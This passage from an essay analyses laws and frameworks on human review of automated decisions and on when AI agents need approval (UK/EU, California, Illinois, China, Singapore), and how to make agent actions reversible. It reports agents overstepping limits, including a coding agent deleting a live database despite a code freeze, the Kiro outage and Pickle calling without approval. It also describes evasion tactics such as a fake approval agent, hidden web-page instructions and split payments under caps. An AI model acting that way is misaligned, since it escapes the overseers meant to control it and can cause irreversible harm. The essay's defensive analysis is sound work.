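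The British test is looser but probably leads to the same conclusion. She acted before the dismissals took effect, which satisfies the test on timing. Her influence is doubtful, particularly if the company requires exactly 60 dismissals and replaces every name she removes with the next one on the list. She could then spare an individual but not question the ranking. Ranking people by their performance at work is also profiling under the statute, and here it determined nearly the whole outcome.

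If a British employer's column for absences includes sick leave, the decision rests partly on health data. A solely automated decision that uses health data is unlawful unless the worker has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data behind it, or a contract or law supports the decision and there is a substantial public interest. A company that relied on its manager's signature could then have made 56 unlawful decisions, whereas without health data they would have been lawful but missing paperwork. In the EU, the company would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 even without health data, and an employee who faces dismissal could hardly consent freely.

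The decisions about the four workers whose files she opened may count as human decisions. Both laws deal with decisions about individuals, so one batch can contain both human and automated decisions, and the average review time for the batch doesn't show which are which.

The pace doesn't prove anything by itself either. If the manager had spent the previous week reading files and talking to supervisors, she would have used the hour of clicking only to record conclusions she had already reached. Spending a whole day looking at the 60 scores, on the other hand, would not have made her any more involved. Neither jurisdiction sets a minimum time per case, which seems to me the right drafting choice. But spending a minute on each case without opening the files is strong evidence that the manager did not make the decisions herself, and an employer would have to rebut it.

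### California's law on dismissal

California also has a statute on this kind of case, SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A year earlier, he vetoed a broader bill that would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, and to independent contractors. According to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025), he objected to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements" and argued that the privacy agency's forthcoming rules partly addressed the same issues. The new law limits its review requirement to the discipline and dismissal of employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

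Under the final text of California's SB 947, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a human corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output for the decision if it can't corroborate that output, or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The Act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports a stricter rule than the statute contains, saying that the new laws ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

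The weak point is the definition of corroboration. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* explains that a manager must support the machine's conclusion with other evidence, such as performance reviews, but the statute lets the reviewer use the data that went into the output instead. The logistics manager could compare a worker's rank with the speed and error figures behind it, find that they match, and record the decision as corroborated. This would catch a typing error or a mix-up between two employees, but it would not reveal that the worker was slow because the company had put her on the heaviest goods, unless the data happened to include that.

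Legislators had considered a stronger version, described in a June 2026 legislative analysis, California Legislature's *SB 947*, in which the reviewer had to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that they also dropped a provision that let workers sue for damages themselves. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are now responsible for enforcement. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so if each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalty for the 60 would be $30,000, quite possibly less than a proper review would cost.

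The Act has two useful features that the privacy rules lack. First, an employer that dismisses someone primarily on the basis of a machine's output must give them a separate written notice that says so, states that a human corroborated the output, and names someone to contact. Second, once someone shows in proceedings that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The logistics company would have to produce its own log, including the 56 files that the manager never opened.

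### Acts reserved to a professional

Some laws avoid the question of how much human involvement is enough by listing which tasks a machine may perform. Illinois did this for psychotherapy in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which is in force. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public in the state, and the Act sorts their uses of AI as follows.

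- They may use it for administrative work, such as appointments, billing and general messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice.
- They may use it for supplementary work, such as keeping records and therapy notes or finding outside resources for a client, if they keep full responsibility for the result. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written information and consent.
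- They may let it draft therapeutic recommendations or a treatment plan only if they review and approve the draft.
- They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states.

Human approval matters only for the recommendations and plans. A therapist can't make a chatbot's counselling session lawful by reading and signing the transcript, because the session itself is the reserved act. This makes enforcement much easier, since an inspector who finds software counselling a client doesn't need to establish how closely anyone was watching. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

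For treatment plans, however, the Act requires review and approval without defining review, so a therapist who approves 60 generated plans in an hour raises the same doubts as the logistics manager. She is under more pressure than the manager because she is personally responsible and could lose her licence to practise. Lists also have drawbacks. The ban on therapeutic communication applies to good chatbots as well as poor ones, even when a client would otherwise have nobody to talk to at three in the morning. Legislators who use a list decide in advance that no evidence about a particular product will matter.

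California has taken a similar but less detailed approach to medicine. AB 1979, as PYMNTS describes it, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement but allows AI to advise. This rule covers more situations than the Illinois list but is harder to apply, because a doctor who always follows the AI's advice may have stopped exercising any judgement.

### Do these tests reward a nominal reviewer?

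An organisation avoids substantial legal duties if it can show that a person made the decision. In California, the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions no longer apply, so the organisation does not have to provide notice, access to information or an opt-out under them. In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply. Employing someone to click "confirm" costs little by comparison, so critics can fairly say that the law encourages organisations to do it.

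Adding a nominal reviewer doesn't make a decision count as a person's, because the tests examine what the reviewer was able to do and what they did. Courts have applied the tests this way. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic.

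I find the reply convincing about what the law means but much less so about what happens in practice. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many who use it are probably making solely automated decisions, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* (2026) adds that employers do not realise this. The sample is small, and the finding is a regulator's judgement, not a count. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Presumably some of these employers believe that having a recruiter somewhere in the process satisfies the test, and are not trying to game it.

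The person affected is badly placed to correct a false claim that a human made the decision. A rejected applicant who reads that "our team has reviewed your application" can't see the log of that review. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and SB 947 puts the burden of proof on the employer, but both help only after somebody has complained or a regulator has started looking. The notice required by SB 947 should prompt complaints, but an employer won't send it if it wrongly believes it did not rely "primarily" on the software.

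Organisations would gain less by adding a reviewer if they had to give people notice and an explanation whenever a machine's output weighed heavily in a decision, whether or not a person also took part. This would help more than stricter definitions of review, which would not solve the problem. SCHUFA goes some way towards such a rule, since a score on which a bank draws strongly can trigger the right to an explanation even if a bank employee signs the letter. Reviewers would still be useful. A briefing to the UK Parliament on the reform called the human in the loop "not a panacea" but a working safety net, and noted that the Department for Work and Pensions cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses automated tools to detect benefit fraud. If claimants learned about the machine's part anyway, the department would have less reason to keep a reviewer merely for appearances.

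## Which steps may an AI agent take without asking?

The rules on automated decisions protect people from what a machine decides about them, but much of an agent's work involves no such decisions. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to buy ten desk chairs for under $2,000. The agent might compare shops, choose a model, sign in to a supplier's app, place the order and pay. This isn't an Annex III use under the EU AI Act, and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to the choice of a chair. The manager still needs to know at which of these steps the agent must stop and ask her.

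In 2026, Singapore and China each published an official framework specifically for AI agents. Both control what an agent does by setting out who must authorise a step. Neither framework is binding law, although China has since added some firmer rules for payments and phones.

### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, its planning commission and its industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. An official of the internet regulator told the press that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, according to Sinocism's translation, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

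The relevant passage is clause 6, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives in a full English translation of the Opinions. It calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision, and for clarity about the permissions each kind requires:

- decisions reserved exclusively for the user;
- decisions that require the user's authorisation;
- decisions that the agent may make autonomously.

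Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them. The agent may never go beyond what the user authorised. These rules apply within the limits of existing law, social morality and ethics.

Clause 6 assigns no specific actions to any of the three groups. The Geopolitechs commentary asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers or submit government forms, and the Opinions don't specify. Putting payments in the second group, for instance, is a reasonable guess about what regulators will decide. The clause also doesn't establish whether regulators, developers or users should set the boundaries. If developers set them, two shopping agents could handle the same order differently, and their developers could both claim to follow the Opinions.

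The line between the second and third groups is not always clear, because people can authorise something in advance. The manager who asked for ten chairs under $2,000 has arguably authorised the order already. If so, the agent can place it without asking again, though to her this would look the same as an autonomous decision. If authorisation has to come immediately before the order, the agent must stop and show her the basket first. The Opinions are compatible with both readings.

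The user's final power to decide is also hard to apply to actions the agent takes by itself. It could mean that the user can veto an action beforehand, undo it afterwards, or only switch the agent off before it does anything else. Any of these might be enough for a draft email. But once the agent has transferred money to a dishonest seller, the user may be unable to undo the transfer, and switching the agent off comes too late to stop it. For steps like this, the power to decide is useful only if the user can exercise it before the agent acts.

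The right to know has a similar gap, since the clause doesn't say when the user must find out. A developer could argue that a log the user can open at any time satisfies the right. That would work poorly for the chairs, because the manager would look only if she already suspected a problem.

Clause 7 of the Opinions calls for built-in rules that constrain an agent's behaviour, and for verifiable, traceable records in important applications. Clause 11 classifies agents by field. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where agents may work, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' own compliance checks, reporting, platform rules and industry codes. An agent that buys chairs would probably fall into this lighter category, even though it spends money. An agent's field therefore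 doesn't determine the authority it needs for a particular step, and even a low-risk field can include steps that a user would want to approve.

Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on managing the risks of agents, describes the Opinions as a policy document. The Opinions set no fines for ignoring clause 6 and no deadline for compliance. The three authorities promised supporting policies, and the Opinions encourage trade associations to write their own rules.

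### Payments and pre-installed agents

Within four months, on 24 August 2026, the Payment and Clearing Association of China published a self-discipline convention on payments by agents, under the guidance of the central bank. According to Wu's Xinhua news report, *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026), members must define the limits of an agent's authority and sign an agreement with the user that makes responsibilities clear. They must sort payment services by risk and protect users' money with measures such as transaction limits. Users must have a convenient way to look up information about agent payments and switch them off.

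The convention sets specific requirements for agents that start payments by themselves. Before introducing such a service, a member must notify the association, assess whether the service works, is secure and meets ethical standards, and have human customer service, risk monitoring, emergency procedures and a way to roll the service back. These requirements don't require a person to approve each payment. Once the service is running, the main controls on payments are the user's agreement and the transaction limit.

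Members must also try out a "know your agent" procedure, modelled on banks' customer identity checks. Caixin's *智能体支付如何防风险* (2026) reports that whoever provides the payment service is responsible for it, and that licensed institutions bear the main responsibility for the security of accounts, transactions, funds and information. This gives users someone to turn to if an agent drains an account. It probably doesn't help the manager if the payment goes through correctly but the chairs are of poor quality.

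Two other Chinese texts deal with what counts as the user's permission. The Korean OhmyNews column *국가 표준 신원코드, 휴대폰 출고 단계부터 심는다* reports that in September a cybersecurity association proposed that agents notify users again at important moments, such as the first launch, a change of permissions or a sensitive operation. The proposal also rejects blanket authorisation and boxes ticked by default, so an agent could not rely on a general "act on my behalf" that the user accepted during installation. This would settle part of the uncertainty about advance authorisation in clause 6, but it is only an association's initiative.

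On 4 November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary convention on agents. It promises users the right to know, the right to choose and final control over "important matters", according to *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The Opinions give users the final say over an agent's autonomous actions in general, whereas under the convention a company could argue that a $15 order isn't important. Limiting users' final say to important matters is probably more practical, since few people want a veto over every search, but companies would then be the first to decide what is important.

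The industry ministry's notice on devices with pre-installed agents is closer to a binding rule, because it relies on the tests a device must pass before connecting to the telephone network. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and similar telecommunications equipment. Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规*, a November 2026 report on the ministry's explanation, lists the notice's main requirements. Manufacturers must verify during these tests that the agent and the device work together properly, and must have the risk of telecom fraud assessed. Agents should carry a unique identity code based on national standards. Before upgrading an agent on phones already in use, a company must submit a plan to the ministry stating which users the upgrade will reach and how it will protect their data.

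The notice doesn't sort an agent's steps into the three groups of clause 6 either, but it does require the developer's consent, which clause 6 doesn't mention. App stores must get developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents operate their apps. Without that consent, an agent may not force access to the app, even if the user has told it to.

### When the user's permission is not enough

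The requirement for the app's consent followed an incident in December 2025. A phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent tried to operate the messaging app WeChat and the payment app Alipay by reading the screen and simulating taps, but was blocked, according to OhmyNews. The apps' owners objected to the agent's access, even though users may have been happy to allow it.

Chinese lawyers call the requirement for both permissions "dual authorisation". The Guangzhou Internet Court applied it in a recent dispute over an open-source chatbot that could click and send messages in other companies' apps. The plaintiff, which ran one of those apps, complained that the software used deep system permissions to get around its technical protections. According to Mondaq, the court ordered the defendant to stop offering the software for download, stop bypassing the protections and take down tutorials on how to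 do it. Making the software free and open-source did not excuse the defendant. This was an interim order to prevent further harm, so it is weaker authority than a final judgment.

*AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (Ji, 2026), an opinion piece on who must authorise an agent's access to data, argues that the user's permission should normally be enough. Ji objects to dual authorisation, which requires the app's approval as well as the user's. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou. Nobody would object if she pressed the "search" button herself, but under dual authorisation it would be unlawful for the agent to press it for her unless the airline's app had approved the agent. A company offering an agent would also need permission from thousands of apps, some of which belong to its competitors.

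The argument has support in Chinese legislation. The data protection statute makes the individual's consent a basis for using personal data, with no mention of a second consent from the platform that stores it. The unfair competition law, as revised in 2025, forbids businesses to obtain other companies' data by fraud, coercion or the circumvention of technical protections. Ji reads this as a rule about improper methods that excludes a general duty to ask first. But an agent often needs to get around a technical protection because the platform has refused it entry, and in such cases the rule about methods in effect enforces the platform's refusal.

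Courts elsewhere have not settled the matter. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser included an agent that could shop on Amazon through the user's account. Mondaq interprets the case as a sign that a user's permission doesn't count as the platform's. That interpretation has been harder to defend since August 2026, when a US appeals court lifted the preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Ji, the court considered that the user was accessing Amazon herself, with her own credentials and a tool of her choice, so the access was hard to call unauthorised. However, lifting the injunction doesn't decide the whole case, and the ruling concerns American law.

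The comparison between the traveller's finger and the agent's click also leaves out a difference in risk. A person who reads a product page won't carry out instructions hidden in its code, but an agent might. OhmyNews points out that remote control of someone's screen is a standard method of financial fraud. An app can't easily tell a welcome agent from a thief. These are good reasons for a platform to require identification and block suspicious behaviour, but weaker reasons for letting a shop exclude every agent except its own. Ji accepts that platforms have a legitimate concern about large-scale automation, and that a single general authorisation may not match the task an agent later performs.

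South Korea shows what happens without common rules. OhmyNews reports that Pickle, an agent that makes bookings and handles paperwork, logs in to shopping sites and a government portal with its users' names and passwords. A password usually lets an agent do everything the account holder can, including things the account holder never meant to delegate, and the website may be unable to tell which of them acted. Pickle also admitted making phone calls without prior approval, and apologised. In November it connected to the messaging app KakaoTalk and suspended the connection within a day.

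### Singapore's approval points

Singapore's framework starts with the organisation that uses the agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The digital minister announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly.

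Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they build the agents or use someone else's.

**Limits come first.** Before an organisation deploys an agent, it should consider seven factors, which Mondaq sets out:

- how much error the field of work can tolerate;
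- whether the agent has access to sensitive data;
- whether it connects to external systems;
- whether it can take real actions, and whether they are reversible;
- how autonomous it is;
- how complex the task is;
- how exposed the system is to the outside world.

The first four factors mainly affect how much damage a mistake can do, and the last three mainly affect how likely a mistake is. A company can adjust several of them without changing the model. For example, it could give the chair-buying agent a list of five approved suppliers, which would reduce its exposure to malicious websites and simplify its task.

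For high-risk agents, the framework also recommends tracing how untrusted data enters the system and where it could influence a tool. In the purchase, every product description would be untrusted data because an outsider wrote it, and the tool to worry about is the payment function.

Each agent should have its own identity, with a record of the person or department it acts for. Its permissions should depend on its role, its task and its user, and should never exceed the user's. If an office manager may spend only $1,000 without a director's signature, the agent can't spend $2,000 because she asked it to. If the agent used her password instead, that limit would hold only if every website enforced her employer's spending rules, which is unlikely.

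**Only some steps need human approval.** The framework recommends a human checkpoint for high-risk actions or decisions, irreversible operations and unusual behaviour. Designers can identify the first two in advance. Unusual behaviour can only be recognised while the agent is running, and checking for it catches problems that a list of dangerous actions would miss. For example, one $150 payment to a stationery shop may be routine, but a person should check if the agent makes a twelfth that afternoon.

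The recommendation leaves a lot to the company, which must decide what counts as high-risk and how different from normal an action has to be. Too broad a definition would bury the manager in requests. The framework also asks organisations to audit whether their oversight works, and this is more demanding than setting up a checkpoint and assuming that people will use it well. (A later section examines how users respond to agents' requests for approval.)

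**People must be answerable for the agent.** The organisation should establish who is responsible at each stage of the agent's life, both internally and between itself and its suppliers. One reason is that software can impersonate an approver. Mondaq describes an attack in which someone inserts a fake approval agent into a company's workflow, and the payment agent releases the money when the fake one agrees. The log would show an approval that no person gave. This attack is much harder if the checkpoint has to name an employee and verify that she is the one answering.

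Both frameworks are based on the difference between what an agent can do and what someone has allowed it to do. Singapore's approach has the advantage of enforcing permissions technically. An agent without access to the bank account can't make a payment, however it interprets its instructions. Clause 6 states what the agent may not do, while other clauses encourage the tools that would stop it.

### Ten chairs

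Suppose the manager's agent finds two offers for the ten chairs. The company's usual supplier charges $1,950 and accepts returns for 30 days. A shop the company has never used charges $1,750, but it takes payment only by bank transfer and accepts no returns. The manager may spend up to $2,500. She mentioned only the chairs and the budget in her instruction, so the agent prefers the cheaper offer.

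| Step | China's Opinions | Later Chinese texts | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices | No tier named; probably the agent's decision | Nothing specific to price comparison | No approval needed, within the limits set in advance |
| Chooses the new shop | No tier named | Nothing specific | Approval if the choice counts as unusual |
| Uses the shop's app | Must stay within the user's authorisation | A pre-installed phone agent also needs the developer's consent | Acts under its own identity, with no more rights than the manager |
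| Orders without a right of return | No tier named | Arguably a sensitive operation, so notify again | Approval, because nobody can undo it |
| Pays $1,750 | No tier named | Authorisation agreement and transaction limit | Approval if high-risk or irreversible |
| Afterwards | The user has the right to know and the final say | The payment provider offers information and an off switch | Named people answer for the agent |

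The frameworks hardly differ on comparing prices, where a mistake does little harm as long as the agent only reads. They disagree about the cheaper offer, which is within the budget but changes what the manager can do if the chairs are bad.

Under the Opinions, the result depends on how broadly one reads her instruction. She authorised a purchase under $2,000, and this purchase is within that limit. She neither authorised nor forbade giving up the right to return the chairs, so a lawyer could defend either answer. Clause 6 would help more if it required the agent to ask whenever an offer contains an important term that the user hasn't considered.

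The payment convention includes no check on the deal itself. If the transfer is within the agreed limit and the user has authorised such payments, the provider has no obvious reason to stop it. A limit per transaction also wouldn't prevent the agent from buying the chairs twice. But the provider has to protect the account, so it should notice a payment that nobody authorised.

The oddest difference comes from the notice on devices, which treats similar agents differently even when the purchase, the instruction and the risk to the manager's money are the same. If she uses an agent that came with her phone, the shop must have agreed to let agents operate its app. If she runs a similar agent in a browser on her office computer, the notice doesn't appear to apply, and whether the shop may keep the agent out depends on how the dispute about dual authorisation is resolved.

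Under Singapore's framework, the clearest reason for the agent to stop and ask is that the sale is final. The new supplier may be a second reason. If the agent had chosen the usual supplier, a company following the framework could reasonably let it complete the order without asking, even though that order costs $200 more. Price alone is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should ask.

All this assumes that the approval request contains the right information. In one of Mondaq's examples, a manager approves an urgent transfer because a financial assistant, misled by a forged invoice, recommended it. The office manager could make the same mistake if her screen only displayed "10 chairs, $1,750. Confirm?" Under any of these frameworks, she would have approved the payment without knowing that the shop was new or that the sale was final. To decide for herself, she needs to see the supplier,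 the total, where the money is going and the return terms before she confirms.

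## What makes an AI action bounded and reversible?

The clearest reason for the agent to stop and ask before buying the chairs was that nobody could return them. Singapore's framework recommends human approval for irreversible operations in general, so a company that follows it has to determine which of its agent's operations are irreversible.

An action is reversible only if undoing it is affordable and still possible when an error comes to light. The time it takes to notice the error and the time it takes to repair it must together fit within the period in which a repair still works. Suppose a council's agent deletes tenants' files, the council keeps backups for 30 days, and its auditors check the records every three months. Restoring a file takes an hour, but if the agent deletes the wrong file the day after an audit, the backup will expire two months before the next one. The council could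 make the deletion reversible without changing the agent, either by checking the records every week or by keeping backups for 120 days.

Approval doesn't make an action bounded or reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a design guide for agents in regulated settings, treats approval as a feature of the workflow and reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and how hard a rollback is in practice. The guide sorts agents' reach into five levels, and at the top two the agent writes to outside systems. At level 4 it creates drafts, pending records and other entries that are easy to change. At level 5 it submits final documents, updates official records or makes payments, and undoing these may take a formal cancellation or an appeal. Holding a level 5 payment for 24 hours can turn it into a level 4 action if somebody looks at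 it during the hold, but a director's signature alone can't.

### Technical and practical undo

Restoring a deleted file is a technical undo, because the system returns to its earlier state. A practical undo puts the people affected roughly where they would have been without the mistake. Many actions allow only the technical kind:

- An agent emails a patient's test results to the wrong person. The clinic may be able to delete the message from the recipient's inbox, but she has already read it.
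- Hospital software wrongly moves a patient down the waiting list. A clerk can restore his place in seconds, but not the three months of treatment he missed.
- A company dismisses a worker because of a faulty score. It can reinstate her and pay her lost wages, but by then she may have given up her flat and moved to another city.

Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that reads incoming documents, summarises them and emails each one to the responsible department. Nobody can unsend an email, but they place this step at level 4 because an official who receives the wrong item can correct the mistake. That reasoning seems right for an invoice but less convincing for a sick note, because the wrong office will have read it by the time anyone corrects the error. The tool is the same in both cases, so a list of reversible tools isn't enough to determine whether an action is reversible.

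In their other example, an agent turns the conditions of public funding programmes into rules that software can apply, and saves them in a database without anyone approving each rule. Safin and Balta also put this at level 4, but later mention the risk of "irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions are defensible, because a programmer can correct a wrong rule in minutes, but a community group wrongly told it didn't qualify may already have missed the deadline.

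Undoing an AI agent's action is sometimes unpleasant but still possible. According to an opinion piece on Mondaq, agents' mistakes in mailboxes and file servers usually have a recovery path, "even if it is an embarrassing manual apology".

### What an unnoticed error costs

How much an organisation loses also depends on how often the agent acts and how often it is wrong. A rough estimate multiplies four figures:

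**expected unrecovered loss = number of actions × error rate × share of errors noticed too late × loss per error**

A hypothetical agent pays a thousand £40 refunds a day. If 1% are wrong, it makes ten errors a day. If staff notice 10% of those too late to get the money back, the expected loss is one refund, or £40, a day. Another agent makes ten £50,000 payments a day with the same two rates. It makes one error every ten days on average, and staff notice one in ten of those too late, so the expected loss is £500 a day.

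The two averages would feel very different to the people in charge. The company loses a little on refunds most days, and after a month the manager knows roughly what the agent's mistakes cost. On large payments it loses nothing for weeks or months and then £50,000 at once. Over a year of 250 working days, the company should expect two or three such losses. But there is about an 8% chance that it has none, and a manager who had just had such a year could easily conclude that the agent was safe.

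The formula also shows what each safeguard can do. An approval step reduces the error rate if the reviewer catches mistakes. More frequent checks and a longer cancellation period both reduce the share of errors noticed too late. A cap on each payment limits the loss per error, but it may not reduce the total. If the company caps payments at £5,000 and the agent pays every £50,000 bill in ten parts, it makes ten times as many payments, each a tenth of the size, and the expected loss is still £500 a day. A single wrong account number could affect all ten parts, and then the cap wouldn't reduce the worst loss either.

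The estimate is too low partly because the formula leaves out the cost of correcting the errors that staff notice in time. If each correction takes £5 worth of somebody's time, correcting nine refunds costs £45 a day, which is more than the value of the one refund they miss.

The other simplification is more serious. The formula treats the share of errors noticed too late as a fixed figure, but that share depends on who is checking. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, considers what happens when one AI model checks another. For a mistake to escape, one model has to make it and the other has to miss it. If the two were independent, the escape rate would simply be the product of the two averages. Models trained on similar data tend to find the same things difficult, which adds a covariance, a measure of how far the two rates rise and fall together:

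**escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance of the two rates**

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the checker's errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose the checker in the refund example misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the agent's own, and staff find the missed errors too late. The ratio is 3, and the company loses £120 a day instead of the £40 that a test with planted errors would have predicted.

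The size of the ratio in real systems remains uncertain. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that models fail together across building, defending and testing software. But the paper cites a preprint in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five models by majority vote brought less than half the improvement expected from independent models.

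### Fifty steps

Agents rarely stop after one action. Suppose a job has 50 independent steps, and staff have a 98% chance of fully undoing each one. The chance that they can undo the whole job is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. On average, one step can't be fully undone. To have a 90% chance of undoing everything, they would need about a 99.8% chance of undoing each step.

Safin and Balta point out that the weakest step in a workflow limits how well the whole can work. Reversibility is even more limited, since the 36% figure for the whole job is far below the figure for any single step. If one step is completely irreversible, so is the job. For example, if an agent makes 49 careful, reversible changes to a customer database but also emails the customer list to a competitor, reversing the changes won't undo the disclosure.

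Real steps are often not independent. If all 50 undos rely on the same backup, they will probably succeed or fail together, so the chance of undoing everything could come close to 98%, but in the remaining cases the company may lose everything. Steps can also depend on earlier ones. An agent that enters a wrong address at step 4 may post a contract there at step 20, and correcting the address won't bring the contract back. Testing each undo separately would not reveal this, so engineers need to practise undoing a complete job.

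They can also reorder the work so that the agent prepares everything in draft and takes the irreversible steps last. One check before those steps then covers the whole job, whereas an agent that sends an email after every third change would need a check before each email.

### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

Some combinations of actions are forbidden even though each action is allowed on its own. An agent that needs approval for payments over £1,000 might pay a £5,400 bill in six parts of £900. A housing agent might read an applicant's calendar to find a viewing time, look up an address to estimate the journey, and note that she is busy every Tuesday. If the address belongs to a cancer clinic, the agent now holds health information it had no permission to collect. There is nothing to roll back, because the housing agent didn't change any records.

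The problem gets harder when the steps belong to different agents with different owners. Gardhouse and Oueslati point to risks that arise only from interactions between agents, where no single model's output is harmful by itself. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models acknowledges such risks, but Gardhouse and Oueslati say it gives no guidance on how to reduce them or on whether model developers are responsible for them.

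Limits on combinations of actions can help. The company could cap the daily total for each supplier, which would catch the six payments of £900. It could also stop an agent that has read personal data from sending anything outside the organisation until the job is over. But somebody has to think of each combination in advance, and broad restrictions will also block legitimate work.

### Instructions and enforced limits

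A limit bounds an operation only if something enforces it. An instruction to the agent relies solely on the model's own behaviour, and the model may misunderstand the instruction or follow a contrary one that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a publicised trial, despite an explicit "code freeze", an order to leave the software unchanged. The chief executive of the platform's company said this "should never be possible". The company then separated development data from live data automatically, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. It did not rely on a more strongly worded instruction. Ghanem also notes that a stored snapshot made the database recoverable, so reversibility limited the damage after the instruction failed.

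Safin and Balta call one kind of enforcement "tool fencing". Developers can restrict which targets a tool may reach, for instance by letting a search tool read only one set of documents. They can also restrict the values it accepts, so that a tool for editing case files rejects any entry in a field reserved for officials. Because the check is part of the tool, it blocks a forbidden call before the call has any outside effect, whatever the model's goal.

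| Limit | Enforced version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent's account has no right to delete | Someone gives the account a broader role |
| Spending cap | The bank refuses payments above £500 a day in total | Wrong payments below £500 |
| Time limit | Access ends automatically after an hour | Harm within the hour |
| Test environment | The agent works on a copy with no connection to the live system | A connection that nobody knew about |
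| Staged release | A change reaches 1% of users first and rolls back automatically if errors rise | Faults that the automatic check doesn't measure |

(The next section deals with limits of time and place on weapons.)

These limits are only useful if the agent can't change them. If it can raise its own spending cap, the cap is no better than an instruction. Ghanem therefore reserves some decisions for people in all circumstances, including changing the limits, disabling a safeguard and retraining a model used in the process.

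Developers can also make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. Safin and Balta call this "write staging": the agent creates a provisional entry, and a separate step makes it official. Until then, staff can discard the entry without changing the official record. If the record system has no drafts, developers can add a separate waiting area from which a person makes the final entry, though this adds some delay. Staging achieves very little if drafts become official before staff review them, as when a system makes them official after five minutes but staff check them once each morning.

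### The Kiro outage

An enforced limit can also fail because someone set it too wide. That seems to have happened in the December 2025 outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro, although Amazon disputes important parts of the account given earlier.

According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting outage mainly affected China. Several employees said it was at least the second disruption in recent months involving Amazon's AI tools.

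Amazon calls the event "extremely limited". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to see their spending on Amazon's cloud, in one of 39 regions. It also says that computing, storage and databases kept working and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It calls the claim of a second event "entirely false".

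Amazon denies a report that its AI coding tool, Kiro, caused a service outage, but the two accounts of the safeguards are compatible. Amazon told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". A spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that users configure which actions Kiro can take. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the report that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that no peer review was required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

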